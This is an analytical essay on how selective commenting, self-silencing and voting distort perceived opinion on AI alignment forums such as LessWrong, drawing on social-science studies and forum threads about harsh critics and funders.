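The same arithmetic applies to an alignment post. A post about agent foundations could get mostly supportive comments on the AI Alignment Forum and mostly critical ones on X, with the same disagreement bias k in both places, because different people read it. The balance of supportive and critical comments therefore does not show whether a thread has disagreement bias.

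### Comments as a search for errors

Many people who write critical comments would deny that this is a problem. They would say that comments on a research post are for finding mistakes, and that a hundred people writing "great post" would only make the mistakes harder to see. One sound objection can refute an argument no matter how many people like it, so to them it hardly matters whether the objector is typical. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in the fundraising story, where a reader might say that the nonprofit's mission did have basic problems and that people ought to discuss them.

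There is a lot to be said for this. An author who is about to spend two years on an agenda is better off with five serious objections than with a fair sample of opinion. Study 2 even gives it some support, since the students mostly wanted to answer opposing comments that they thought were bad. (People may well judge an argument more harshly because they dislike its conclusion, so this is weaker support than it looks.)

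If the purpose of comments is to find errors, a thread does not show what the field thinks of an agenda. People who defend their criticism on this basis cannot also cite the amount of criticism as evidence that researchers have lost faith in the agenda.

Errors are also harder to find in a thread that leaves out agreement. Agreeing comments such as "I reran this and got the same result" or "I looked for a flaw in step three and couldn't find one" are valuable. If people who have checked a claim keep quiet when it holds up, a reader cannot distinguish a claim that twenty people have tested from one that nobody has looked at. People who have checked a claim and think they have nothing to add are often wrong, because a competent person's check is new information.

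Selective response also affects which claims get checked. If people mostly look for errors in claims they already disbelieve, a popular agenda will get less scrutiny than an unpopular one, and the popular agenda's mistakes will last longer. Yudkowsky makes the related point that people taught to spot fallacies may look for them only in arguments they dislike.

Bad objections are less of a worry, because people who disagree with them are also more likely to reply. A supporter with nothing to say about a post may have plenty to say about a poor criticism of it. Buder and colleagues' experiments tested replies to other people's comments, so they apply most directly to this stage of a discussion. But somebody who reads only the first few comments may miss these defenses.

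Yudkowsky likes the synagogue's arrangement, in which people with objections raised them at some other time, but he does not generally ask critics to be quiet. For readers who reject that arrangement, he asks only that supporters speak up as well. If people could bring themselves to do this, it would answer most of the complaint about bias without losing any objections.

### From political posts to alignment forums

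Most of the evidence above concerns subjects that make people angry, such as gun control, vaccines and climate change, whereas posts about sparse autoencoders seldom do. If outrage drives the effect, k should be lower in technical discussions, and the result for smartphone brands suggests that it could fall to about 1 when people don't much care. Well-argued posts also may not draw extra disagreement, if alignment researchers are like the students who were no keener to answer a good opposing comment than a good friendly one. Technical objections are also riskier to post than political ones, because commenters who get the details wrong will look foolish in front of people they may want to work with, and the wish to avoid that can lead to self-silencing.

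Alignment researchers often care strongly about which agenda wins. Some believe the choice affects whether humanity survives, which makes it a topic more like vaccines than smartphones. Posts about agendas also tend to urge people to work on one thing or stop working on another, and on Facebook, such calls for action provoked opponents most. Alignment forums also have a custom of rewarding objections and a voting system that lets people agree without writing anything. All of these factors can lead disagreement to draw more comments even when nobody is outraged.

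The best guess for k therefore seems to be somewhat above 1 for a LessWrong post that defends a disputed agenda, and k is probably higher for a post that most of the forum's users reject. How far above 1 is much harder to judge. The student experiments suggest perhaps 1.6 and the climate forum suggests between 2 and 3.5, but both estimates depend on assumptions, and neither comes from people discussing their own profession. For a purely technical post, such as a report of an interpretability experiment, k could easily be close to 1.

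None of these studies coded comments from LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. Coding them would be harder than coding replies to Musk, all but 3% of which the researchers could classify. Many comments on a technical post ask a question, suggest an extension or correct a detail, so a coder would have to separate the commenter's view of that point from their view of the agenda. Even a perfect count would give only the balance of opinion among commenters. Calculating k would also require finding out what the silent readers thought.

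## Why many alignment researchers stay silent in public

People who read a post and say nothing may disagree with it. Some have no new objection to add, but others withhold an objection because posting it would take too long, start an unpleasant argument or harm their career. When enough critics withhold objections, k falls, and it can fall so far that the comments understate disagreement, just as eBay's ratings understated dissatisfaction.

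### The reasons researchers give

In May 2019, Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, went to a retreat with many alignment researchers. The vast majority of them wrote nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or much less than Dai would have liked, although many knew the sites and read some of the posts. Dai had no chance to ask them why and instead posted a list of guesses on LessWrong and invited additions.

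Much of Dai's list was about being judged in public, including harsh criticism, downvotes, the feeling of "losing" a debate when the other person gets more upvotes, and the risk of a permanent record of having been wrong. Other items were that writing takes more effort than talking, that replies come late or never, and that public debate is more adversarial than private conversation. Dai also pointed out that people differ in how much these things bother them. A forum unpleasant enough to keep out bad comments from thick-skinned people will also keep out some good comments from sensitive ones.

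Respondents said a lot about the effort of commenting in public. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had once moved a discussion with another researcher from forum comments to private messages. He estimated that this helped them reach a shared understanding about five times faster, mainly because they could answer each other in real time. It also helped somewhat that each could state a point without justifying it and that only one other person had to follow. Another participant avoided quick comments because they would contain mistakes that people forgive in conversation but hold against a writer. A third did not want karma to pull their judgement of research towards the average taste on LessWrong, which they did not think was very good.

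All these answers come from people willing to post in a LessWrong thread, so they presumably don't include the reasons of the researchers at the retreat who never posted on LessWrong. Dai suggested that the LessWrong team survey those researchers.

Silence is normal for readers of any kind. In a typical week in late 2024, according to an answer in *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, LessWrong had about 40,000 logged-out visitors, 4,000 logged-in users and 400 commenters. So only about one in ten of the people who logged in wrote a comment that week. In the site's 2016 community survey, two-thirds of some 2,000 respondents had never posted anything, and 85% had not commented in the past year. (The forum was in decline at the time, and many of its users had moved elsewhere.)

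The 2016 survey also asked what was wrong with LessWrong. One user looked through the answers, without running statistical tests, and found that people who had commented had more complaints on average than people who had not. But respondents who ticked an unusually large number of complaints were more likely than others to have never commented. The complaints were about a website, not research agendas, but they suggest that some of a forum's most dissatisfied readers never comment.

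### "Viewpoint X"

Shah did post on the two forums, but was discouraged mainly by the fact that most people there shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that Shah did not. Shah first called this the viewpoint of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute), then decided that the label was not quite right and switched to "viewpoint X". Shah never defined it exactly, but listed some features:

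- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems
- a strong focus on utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants
- an expectation that any idea should connect, by a chain of logical steps, to a full solution to AI safety
- more interest in exact precision than in robustness to errors, as if alignment were a scientific problem and not an engineering one
- a "security mindset", which roughly means assuming that any weakness in a design will eventually cause a failure.

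Shah thought that most of these were reasonable in moderation, and objected mainly to the emphasis on precision and on explicit utility functions.

Dai asked whether viewpoint X showed up in the votes, the posts or the replies, and Shah said all three. Excluding newsletters and a retrospective, Shah classed all of the last twenty or so Alignment Forum posts as viewpoint X. Shah also had trouble remembering any comments from outside it.

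Shah's evidence about votes came from a series of posts on value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people want. The third chapter contained the view Shah really wanted to get across. Shah expected it to fit badly with viewpoint X, and wrote the first two chapters partly to show readers who held that viewpoint why somebody might think differently. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the first two.

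Shah's problem with disagreeing in public was that a critical comment from somebody who held viewpoint X would probably not be useful, but Shah would feel obliged to answer it. Shah did not describe being afraid to disagree. Talking to people who shared or at least understood Shah's views was more rewarding, and many of them worked in the same research centre. Dai wished those conversations would happen online, where people outside the centre could follow them.

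A single researcher sorted the posts and declined to define the label used. Readers often drop out of a long series, which could explain some of the third chapter's lower score, but a few early posts that fitted viewpoint X badly also did worse than their neighbours. Another participant in the thread went through the list of Alignment Forum members and gave some independent support, since the members seemed to represent viewpoint X much better than they represented the field. But Dai had noticed at the retreat that many MIRI researchers no longer insisted on a logical path to a full solution, or said they never had.

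The thread is also more than seven years old, so it is poor evidence of which views dominate either forum today. It is still a good example of how dissent can disappear. Shah planned to keep posting, but another researcher who thinks a whole line of work starts from the wrong assumptions is unlikely to say so under each new post, and may stop taking part. The posts then seem to face little fundamental disagreement.

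### The spiral of silence

Each time a researcher who rejects viewpoint X stops posting, X makes up a larger share of the remaining posts, which gives the next dissenter less reason to post. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a similar process in the 1970s and named it the spiral of silence. In her theory, people fear social isolation, so they keep an opinion to themselves when they think most of the group disagrees. The opinion then seems rarer than it is, and more of the people who hold it fall silent. The process can start even when people are wrong about what the majority thinks. Some people, however, speak up even when they know they are outnumbered.

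In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Dora Zhao, Diyi Yang and Michael Bernstein tested the theory in Reddit's political communities. They used a language model to propose topics members would disagree about, such as affirmative action and military spending, and had active members check that the topics fit the community. Other members then said which of two opinions on a topic they held, whether they thought most of the community shared it, and how likely they were to post it from their main account. The final analysis used 439 responses from 58 people across twelve communities.

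Participants were unlikely to post or undecided about posting 72.1% of the time when they thought they were in the minority, and about half of the time when they thought they were in the majority. Feeling outnumbered therefore accounts for perhaps 20 to 25 percentage points of the silence. Averaged across the subjects, participants were about twice as likely to post an opinion when they thought the majority shared it.

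The survey helps separate self-silencing from having nothing to add. It asked participants to imagine that nobody had yet made their point, and the researchers excluded any opinion that a participant thought the community should not allow. Participants were willing to upvote about half of the minority opinions that they would not post themselves.

Participants were more willing to post minority opinions in communities they saw as diverse. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived diversity was associated with a 0.29-point increase in willingness to post them, on a seven-point scale. Diversity made no clear difference for majority opinions. If the same is true of alignment forums, a visible mix of agendas would encourage people to defend the less popular ones.

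The researchers had expected people to feel safer in communities whose moderators removed more posts, but participants' willingness to post minority opinions was 0.31 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the removal rate. People may fear that moderators will remove their posts, or suspect the moderators of bias. With only twelve communities, though, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The highest removal rate, 41.5%, was in r/changemyview, a community for people to argue with opinions they reject.

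The study covered political topics and measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Reddit users can also stay pseudonymous more easily than researchers who want credit for their comments. This suggests that self-silencing could be stronger among professional alignment researchers than among hobbyists who comment alongside them.

### Funders, employers and colleagues

Alignment researchers depend on a small number of funders. In 2023, a writer on the EA Forum who had done some grantmaking and knew many of effective altruism's funders personally admitted to still being very nervous around them. The writer explained that there are only a few funders, their opinions seem closely correlated, and upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban from almost every senior position in the movement. Even if no funder has punished anyone, an employee or grant applicant who sees a 3%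 chance of lasting resentment, and nothing to gain personally from speaking up, has reason enough to stay quiet.

The same writer thought that the people best able to criticise an agenda generally say little in public, while the loudest critics have less to lose and often know less. If that is true, the public objections to an agenda may be weaker than the ones its supporters never hear. A philosopher who had often criticised parts of effective altruism replied that doing so was stressful. The philosopher also said that many people had privately expressed doubts about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, but had concluded that it was not smart to say so publicly.

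The EA Forum writer had also very rarely seen a funder criticise an organisation publicly, and observed that funders signal a low opinion mainly by not giving money. Applicants and onlookers can't tell much from this, since a funder may reject an interpretability project because it doubts interpretability, doubts the team or has run out of money.

People with power can also misread the situation. The philosopher added in the reply that a funder who works mainly with like-minded people may get plenty of pushback on details. The funder could easily conclude that everyone feels free to speak, when those with more basic disagreements have said nothing.

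Some evidence points against a general climate of fear. An academic who runs a blog critical of effective altruism reported that effective altruists regularly invited them to speak and were more open to criticism than many other communities the academic belonged to. The EA Forum writer also thought people in AI safety discussed strategies and research directions candidly, and saw more need for criticism of organisations. Fear of funders may therefore distort opinion about agendas less than opinion about the groups that pursue them. The two are hard to separate when one organisation does most of the work on an agenda, because criticising the agenda then comes close to criticising the people whose jobs depend on it.

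Researchers also face milder pressure from colleagues. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) that nearly every professional setting he has been in contained "mutual reputation protection alliances", in which people speak well of each other and expect the same in return. These alliances harm outsiders who need honest judgements, such as a student choosing a supervisor.

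Employees of AI companies must also consider confidentiality, and readers may take anything they write as the company's position. Answering one question can also invite others. In a thread on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, an Anthropic employee replied to a post about the company and received a list of further demands, including that Anthropic publish the agreement behind the trust that helps govern it. Another commenter thought the demands were fair in this case because the employee had seemed to ask for pressure, but that company staff should generally be able to join a discussion without having to address other topics. An employee who expects to have to defend everything the company does might prefer not to comment on a research agenda at all.

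### The dispute over harsh critics

LessWrong's users disagree about whether harsh critics cause this silence or make up for it. Much of the argument has been about Said Achmiz, a commenter known for asking authors for definitions and examples and saying bluntly when their answers did not satisfy him. In *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, a moderator wrote that Achmiz and the writer Duncan Sabien were probably among the five most complained-about users since the site's relaunch, and that both had many good qualities. In August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz for three years, after spending around a hundred hours on the problem in almost every one of the previous seven years.

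Habryka agrees that LessWrong needs people who tear bad ideas apart, and credits Achmiz with helping it avoid empty professional politeness. But he objects to the burden on authors, guessing that a proper answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long as the comment took to write. The critic can leave at any time, while an author who doesn't answer may seem to have no answer. Habryka describes threads in which an author writes several long explanations, is told each time that they are inadequate, and gives up feeling that "a lot of people on LessWrong hate you". He thinks that by then almost nobody is voting except moderators and a few very active users, though he was not certain and had not checked the voting records. If so, the author may mistake the opinion of a few people for that of the whole site.

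Sabien makes a similar argument about incentives in *Killing Socrates*. If a community gives critics as much credit as the people they criticise, more people will choose criticism, because it is easier. The authors who are most sensitive, or least attached to the site, leave first. This raises the proportion of critics, which leads more authors to leave. Sabien quotes another user, Vaniver, who asked authors what it would take for them to write more on LessWrong. They said harsh comments were a huge drawback, and the commenter they complained about most did not write posts.

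Sabien had a long-running conflict with Achmiz and is not a neutral witness, but other people have described the same reaction. The user who copied the essay to the EA Forum from an anonymous account said they had more or less stopped posting on both forums for the reasons Sabien gives. One person replied that several central figures in effective altruism hated posting on the EA Forum and were scared of the comments.

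The fullest defence of Achmiz comes from his friend Zack Davis, who has written more than a hundred LessWrong posts. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis (2026) argues that a forum can force authors to get their arguments right only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including errors the author considers minor. He notes that the discouraged authors whose complaint Habryka reports do not say their critics were mistaken. Authors who disliked Achmiz's comments could already ban him from their own posts, which would have left other authors, including Davis, free to hear from him. Davis recalls explaining a favourite analogy in a draft several times before cutting it because Achmiz kept objecting. He thinks most people would have noticed his fondness for it and politely given in.

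If most people would give in, one stubborn critic may speak for many others. A user replying to *Banning Said Achmiz and broader thoughts on moderation* described Achmiz as a voice for "a larger and less vocal set of people", including themselves, who found some popular posts badly reasoned but did not say so. Another user announced that they were leaving LessWrong in protest. Wei Dai also opposed discouraging critics, even though Dai's 2019 list of disincentives had begun with harsh criticism. Dai argued that criticism is thankless because people soon forget both the post and the objection when a critic is right, while a mistaken critic's embarrassing comment stays up under a popular post. Dai concluded that discouraging low-effort criticism would reduce the amount of criticism without improving it. Habryka disagreed, saying that he and others who write many critical comments are more willing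 to do so when threads do not turn into battles of attrition.

A former lurker also replied, saying they had been afraid of Achmiz and that he accounted for about one-eighth of their decision to drift away. They posted only because someone elsewhere had encouraged them to. That person explained that they had also offered $5 to anyone who disagreed with the ban and would come and say so. Without this kind of prompting, people who are too intimidated to comment will mostly be missing from discussions about them.

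Both sides may be right about different people. A harsh critic can drive off authors who dislike conflict while also voicing objections that more cautious readers keep to themselves. Visible criticism is a bad measure of how many people disagree, because a person who writes a hundred comments may share their views with a large silent group or with nobody, and readers can't tell which from the comments. The evidence is almost entirely personal testimony, so it cannot show whether LessWrong loses more in good posts because of harsh critics than it gains from their good objections.

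### How selective response and self-silencing combine

Selective response leads people to comment when they disagree with a post, while self-silencing keeps them from commenting when they disagree with the forum. Only the first affects people who hold the forum's majority view, but both affect people who hold a minority view. When a post defends the majority view, people in the minority therefore have both a reason to comment and a reason to stay silent.

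Suppose a forum has 1,000 readers, of whom 800 favour one research agenda and 200 favour a rival. Without self-silencing, 1% of readers comment when they agree with a post and 2% when they disagree, so k is 2. Now suppose supporters of the rival agenda feel outnumbered and comment half as often, whether or not they agree with the post.

A post defending the rival agenda gets sixteen objections (2% of its 800 opponents) and one supportive comment (0.5% of its 200 supporters). A post defending the majority's agenda gets eight supportive comments (1% of its 800 supporters) and two objections (1% of its 200 opponents). The majority's agenda has a quarter as many opponents as the rival but receives an eighth as many objections.

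In general, let s be the fraction of their usual comments that people in the minority still post, which is 0.5 here. Under posts that defend the minority view, self-silencing removes supporters, so the response ratio rises from k to k/s. Under posts that defend the majority view, it removes critics, so the ratio falls to k × s. Putting these values into the odds formula gives the share of commenters who are critical:

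| | Post defending the majority view | Post defending the minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who disagree | 20% | 80% |
| Critical commenters, no self-silencing (s = 1) | 33% | 89% |
| Critical commenters, s = 0.5 | 20% | 94% |
| Critical commenters, s = 0.25 | 11% | 97% |

When s is 0.5, the thread under the majority's post is accurate, but only because the two biases happen to cancel out. The same cancellation may have occurred in Buder and colleagues' study, where students facing a hostile majority lost their extra eagerness to answer opponents, though the evidence for that result was weak. If s falls to 0.25, the majority's agenda appears to have about half as much opposition as it does. The rival looks worse in every row because both biases work against it. The same forum can therefore exaggerate opposition to one agenda and hide opposition to another, and no single value of k will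 correct both threads.

We don't know s for alignment forums. The Reddit survey suggests about 0.5 for political opinions, if people behave as they say they will. It could be close to 1 for LessWrong's pseudonymous users, if Raemon is right that well-argued dissent does well there. It is probably lower for researchers who would be criticising their funder's or employer's main agenda under their own names. Whether people feel outnumbered also depends on which view they think is in the majority, and that may not be obvious on a forum with dozens of agendas. Two camps could each believe the other dominates, and both would then hold back.

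Some people who disagree with the majority view stop reading as well as commenting. If 100 of the 200 supporters of the rival agenda leave the forum, only 11% of the remaining readers disagree with a post that defends the majority's agenda. With s still at 0.5, 11% of its commenters will be critical too. The comments then accurately reflect the remaining readers' views but show only about half of the opposition that existed before people left. The missing objections may be in private documents or in conversations at a retreat like the one Dai attended.

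## How comments and votes shape beliefs about what others think

Readers who want to know what alignment researchers think of an agenda can see the comments and scores but have to guess the rest. In a survey reported in a September 2026 paper by Donati and Song, 86% of American adults said they at least sometimes read comments on social media. The paper also contains two experiments on how comments affect readers.

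### Comments and reactions under the same posts

Donati and Song worked with Color of Change, the largest online racial justice organisation in the United States. In January and February 2025, they advertised posts on five issues, including voting rights and policing, to about 135,000 Facebook users. These users lived in areas that had voted heavily Democratic, voted heavily Republican or split about evenly in 2020. The users left about 1,500 comments and 12,000 one-click reactions, such as "like", "love" and "angry", on the posts.

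Comments and reactions gave nearly opposite impressions of the audience. The figures below are percentages of the people who saw the posts:

| | Democratic areas | Republican areas |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Supportive comments | about 0.3% | about 0.3% |
| All reactions | 10% | 7.5% |
| Supportive reactions | 9.5% | 7% |

In the Republican areas, roughly a quarter of the comments supported the posts, but more than nine in ten reactions did. Supportive comments were a minority even in the Democratic areas.

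Neither count is a fair sample. Facebook has no reaction for disagreement, and an "angry" under a post about pollution could express anger at the polluter or at the post, so people who disagreed mostly had to comment. Donati and Song had also asked Facebook to show the posts to users likely to respond, which probably brought in sympathisers who press "like" freely.

In a summary of the research, Donati and Song write that men were much more likely than women to comment, while women were more likely to use reactions. Under the average post, fewer than one in five comments included a reason for the position taken, and fewer than half were civil.

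These figures also allow a rough check on k, the response ratio. In the Democratic areas, Republicans won less than 30% of the vote, but about 55% of the comments took a conservative position. If the people who saw the posts voted like their neighbours, and all conservatives disagreed with the posts, k would be at least 2.9. Under the same assumptions, Republicans wrote about 75% of the comments in the Republican areas, where they won over 70% of the vote, so k would be at most 1.3. The most likely reason for the gap is that Facebook selected sympathetic users in the Republican areas, so neither number is a reliable estimate.

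### The experiment on a million users

Between 26 March and 13 April 2025, Donati and Song showed a post about environmental justice to just over a million new users. Facebook's testing tool randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw the post without comments. The others could open the post and find two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Facebook users had written all the comments during the first campaign. Software hid new comments so each group's comments stayed the same. The researchers also kept the numbers of shares and reactions similar across groups.

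Before opening the post, users could see how many comments it had but not what was in them. A comment count made users about 19% more likely to open the post, and the increase was the same in all three groups with comments.

When users could read the comments, two opposing comments raised clicks on the link to the organisation's website by 15% and reactions, comments and shares by 43%, compared with no comments. Neither two supportive comments nor one comment of each kind had a clear effect on either measure.

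These percentages are large partly because the starting rates were very low. The 43% rise amounts to nine extra reactions, comments or shares per 100,000 people, or about 24 in the whole group that saw opposing comments. The difference between opposing and supportive comments held up under a stricter statistical test, but many other estimates became less precise. The effects were clearest in Republican areas, and were small and uncertain in Democratic ones.

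About nine-tenths of the extra activity under opposing comments supported the organisation. Donati and Song suggest that supporters may have spoken up because they saw opposition, or that opponents saw their point already made and moved on. Both explanations fit the earlier evidence that people reply when they disagree and have something to add. They also make the amount of activity under a criticised post hard to interpret, since a busy thread about an agenda might look like a sign of trouble when much of the activity comes from people defending it.

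### The survey experiment

Facebook's data record what users clicked but not what they came to believe, so Donati and Song showed three of the posts to 3,868 Americans on Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money. Participants saw all three posts with no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing ones.

Both kinds of comment made people spend about 40% longer on the posts, but only opposing comments changed their attitudes, moving them 0.12 standard deviations away from the organisation's position. The researchers also entered participants in a $100 lottery and asked whether they would give any winnings to Color of Change. About 73% of those who saw no comments promised a donation. Opposing comments lowered this share by 5.3 percentage points (7.2%) and the average amount by about 10%. Supportive comments had no clear effect on donations, and neither kind changed how many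 people signed up for the newsletter.

Seeing two comments from strangers made people a little less generous, even though most of the comments gave no reasons. This may be because readers took the comments as a sign of what other people thought. Donati and Song tested this by asking participants to guess how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about racial inequality, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. Democrats who had seen opposing comments thought progressive views were less common than Democrats who hadn't seen them did. The shift was smaller among Republicans and could have been due to chance, and there was no shift among independents.

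This is direct evidence that critical comments can change perceived consensus, but it is limited to one party. The change in perceived consensus also cannot explain the whole fall in donations, because opposing comments reduced giving among Republicans at least as much as among Democrats. Some participants may have found the comments persuasive, or thought less of an organisation that attracted criticism.

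Every post in both experiments took a progressive position, so every opposing comment was also conservative. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of conservative opinions. Only the effect of disagreement would matter for a forum post about interpretability.

### Why criticism carries more weight

The survey participants moved towards the critics but not towards the supporters. This would be expected from negativity bias, the tendency to give negative information more weight than equally strong positive information. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, mention a related tendency, that people generally pay more attention to negative content and may remember it better.

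Donati and Song offer another explanation, which does not assume that negative information has a special effect. An opposing comment stands out because it contrasts with the post and may surprise the reader. A supportive comment repeats what the reader has just read, so it gives them little reason to change their mind.

The two explanations make different predictions about a post that attacks a research agenda. If readers give extra weight to criticism as such, comments that join the attack should affect them most. If they give extra weight to comments that contrast with the post, comments that defend the agenda should affect them most. The Facebook posts all argued for their cause, so the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If the contrast explanation is right, comments will make an agenda look less popular under a post that promotes it and more popular under a post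 that attacks it.

Readers may also think that commenters are angrier than they are. The psychologist William Brady asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote certain messages, then asked other people to judge the same messages. The judges inferred more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the group's outrage and to see its members as more extreme. Someone who writes "I don't see how this could ever scale" about an oversight proposal may have only a mild doubt, but a reader may take it for contempt.

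### Forgetting the people who said nothing

A reader could correct for most of the disagreement bias in comments by thinking about the people who did not comment. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people make this kind of correction when the task involves only numbers and nobody has a reason to prefer one answer.

Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The task had four steps:

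1. The participant saw one of the six numbers.
2. They guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. The computer showed them more numbers, chosen to fit the guess. If the guess was "above", it showed all the remaining numbers over 100, adding lower ones only if needed to reach three. It kept the rest hidden.
4. The participant estimated the average and earned more for a more accurate answer.

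Participants knew this rule, and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

In one round, participants first saw 150 and then 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130, but two more were hidden. Anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that both were under 100, which made them 70 on average. Including them brings the average to 110, which happened to be exactly right. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group, the computer showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, which added no new information. The median answer there was 110, so people could do the calculation when all the numbers were on the screen.

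Enke scored answers from 0, if the participant fully accounted for the hidden numbers, to 1, if the participant ignored them. The average score was about 0.5, but in the main task and two close variants, 60% of participants were best described by a score of 0 or 1.

Enke argues that participants mostly didn't think of the hidden numbers at all. Many ignored them even when the computer had hidden them at random, which left no bias to work out. A short on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half. Harder sums increased it, apparently because they left people with less attention to spare. Participants who had done six practice rounds, and seen the right answer after each, did no better than the rest.

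In the earlier example, a post with 1,000 readers drew comments from twelve critics and seven supporters. Someone who corrected perfectly for unequal comment rates would conclude that 30% of readers disagreed, while someone who forgot the silent readers would conclude that 63% did. If people read threads as Enke's participants read numbers, many would settle on one of those two figures, and the average belief would be about 47%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them, and nobody who reads a forum knows k.

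Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found the same neglect in an investment game where players could learn from each other's results. It was more severe when the other players were more sophisticated, probably because good investors avoid bad projects, which makes the visible results less typical of all the projects they considered. An expert forum may mislead in a similar way, because the more its members save their comments for strong objections, the less those comments reflect what they think of most posts.

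### Hearing one voice as many

Counting comments instead of people exaggerates the share of critics when critics comment more than others. Readers who judge by feel may make the same mistake, because repeated opinions seem familiar and familiar opinions seem popular. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007), Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues showed that an opinion seemed more widely shared when one group member expressed it three times than when that person expressed it once. The effect was larger when three different people expressed it, but repetition by one person produced much of the same effect. The effect of repetition did not depend on participants being confused about who was speaking.

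Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Americans' beliefs about Reddit. Across three studies with 1,090 people, the average participant thought that over 40% of accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment (the paper gives both 43% and 41.5%). The true figure over the eighteen months in question was 3.1%. Participants accurately judged how much content these accounts produced, but thought it came from many moderately active accounts when it came from a small number of very active ones.

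The size of the gap depends partly on the definition. Software counted a comment as severely toxic only if it estimated that nine in ten people would see it that way. If five in ten were enough, 33% of accounts would qualify, and the overestimate would shrink to about eight percentage points. But misunderstanding the definition does not seem to explain the overestimate. In the second study, participants were good at identifying which of twenty sample comments the software had classed as toxic, yet 177 of the 185 still guessed too high.

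A more mundane explanation is that people overestimate small groups of almost any kind because they shift their guesses about unfamiliar percentages towards the middle. Lee and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the error. If so, people would overestimate a 3% minority of critics even if they had never read a comment, and comments would be only one cause of the error. The same habit would also make people underestimate large majorities, such as the readers who quietly agree with a popular post.

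In the third study, participants who learned the true number felt better, were less inclined to think that Americans were in moral decline, and had a more accurate idea of how much other people disliked harmful content. Their general cynicism and trust in human nature did not change.

### Vocal minorities

In 2024, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel reviewed the evidence and compared social media to a funhouse mirror. *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, by Yang, Young and Vela, summarises their conclusion that a few extreme and outspoken people distort the picture of society. In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Lisa Oswald and four colleagues describe a small minority who write most political content and a silent majority whose opinions stay hidden. They warn that researchers who study posts can, like the public, mistake the minority's opinions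 for those of the majority.

Both arguments come from existing studies and are mainly about politics. They also assume that people who speak up are more extreme than the rest. On an alignment forum, this could be true of some regulars and false of others, such as those who comment often because they enjoy checking proofs.

There is also evidence that people's impressions of a group are only loosely related to what its members write. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) ran the four-week Reddit discussions with 520 Americans. They asked participants each week how toxic the discussion was, and measured toxicity with software. The participants' ratings were only weakly related to the software's (a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match), although there were only six groups and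 none was very toxic.

Of the 520 participants, 331 posted at least one comment. Those who followed the discussion without posting were more likely to think it toxic and disrespectful, but among those who did post, the people who wrote the most also tended to find it toxic. Evidently, some people who think a discussion is hostile stay silent, while others post more. Both reactions mean that readers see a smaller share of comments from people who think the discussion is going fine.

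### What votes add

Votes can correct some of this because voting takes little effort. Under the racial justice posts, reactions outnumbered comments by about eight to one. A score therefore usually reflects the responses of more people than the comment thread does, including some who agree but don't comment.

People also choose whether to vote, so the odds formula applies to votes too, with its own value of k. Suppose that 10% of the 700 readers who agree with a post cast an agreement vote, and 15% of the 300 who disagree cast a disagreement vote. The tally is 70 to 45, which puts disagreement at 39%, much closer to the true 30% than the 63% in the comments. But if readers who disagree mostly say so in the comments instead of voting, k for votes might fall below 1, and the tally would make the post look more popular than it is.

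Some votes also count for more than others, and voters influence each other. For the 2013 paper *Social Influence Bias*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave one artificial upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments than comments without the extra vote, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. When the researchers gave a comment an artificial downvote, later readers tended to cancel it out with upvotes. The strength of the herding depended on the topic.

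If the same happens on alignment forums, an early upvote from a friend could noticeably raise a post's final karma, while an early downvote would do less lasting harm. Votes would then make opinion look more favourable than it is, while comments make it look less favourable. A high score and a hostile thread may mean that readers are divided, but these two biases would also produce that pattern if most readers liked the post.

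Votes may also affect later comments. In the Reddit discussions, Oswald and colleagues found that people whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes wrote more comments afterwards. The analysis was exploratory and the votes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between popular and unpopular commenters could explain part of the result. If upvotes do encourage people to comment, a forum's majority can increase its share of the comments by upvoting what it agrees with. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* suggests that platforms instead give positive feedback to posts that express a diversity of views.

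Readers cannot tell from any of these scores how many people saw a post and did nothing. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a proposal from Oswald and the other iceberg researchers to show people measures of passive use, such as view counts. A line reading "1,000 readers, 19 commenters" above a thread would work much like Enke's reminder. It would make the 981 people who didn't comment harder to forget, although it wouldn't show what they thought.

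### The argument over agreement votes on posts

LessWrong lets users cast agreement votes on comments but not on posts, and users have repeatedly asked for them on posts too. Their main argument is that people already use karma to show whether they agree with a post. One user described a strong human urge to reduce a post to "yay" or "boo" and then announce the result. A separate vote would let people express agreement or disagreement without using karma, which could go back to measuring whether a post was worth reading. Supporters also argue that the present system drives away people with minority opinions, because readers who merely disagree with them push their karma below zero.

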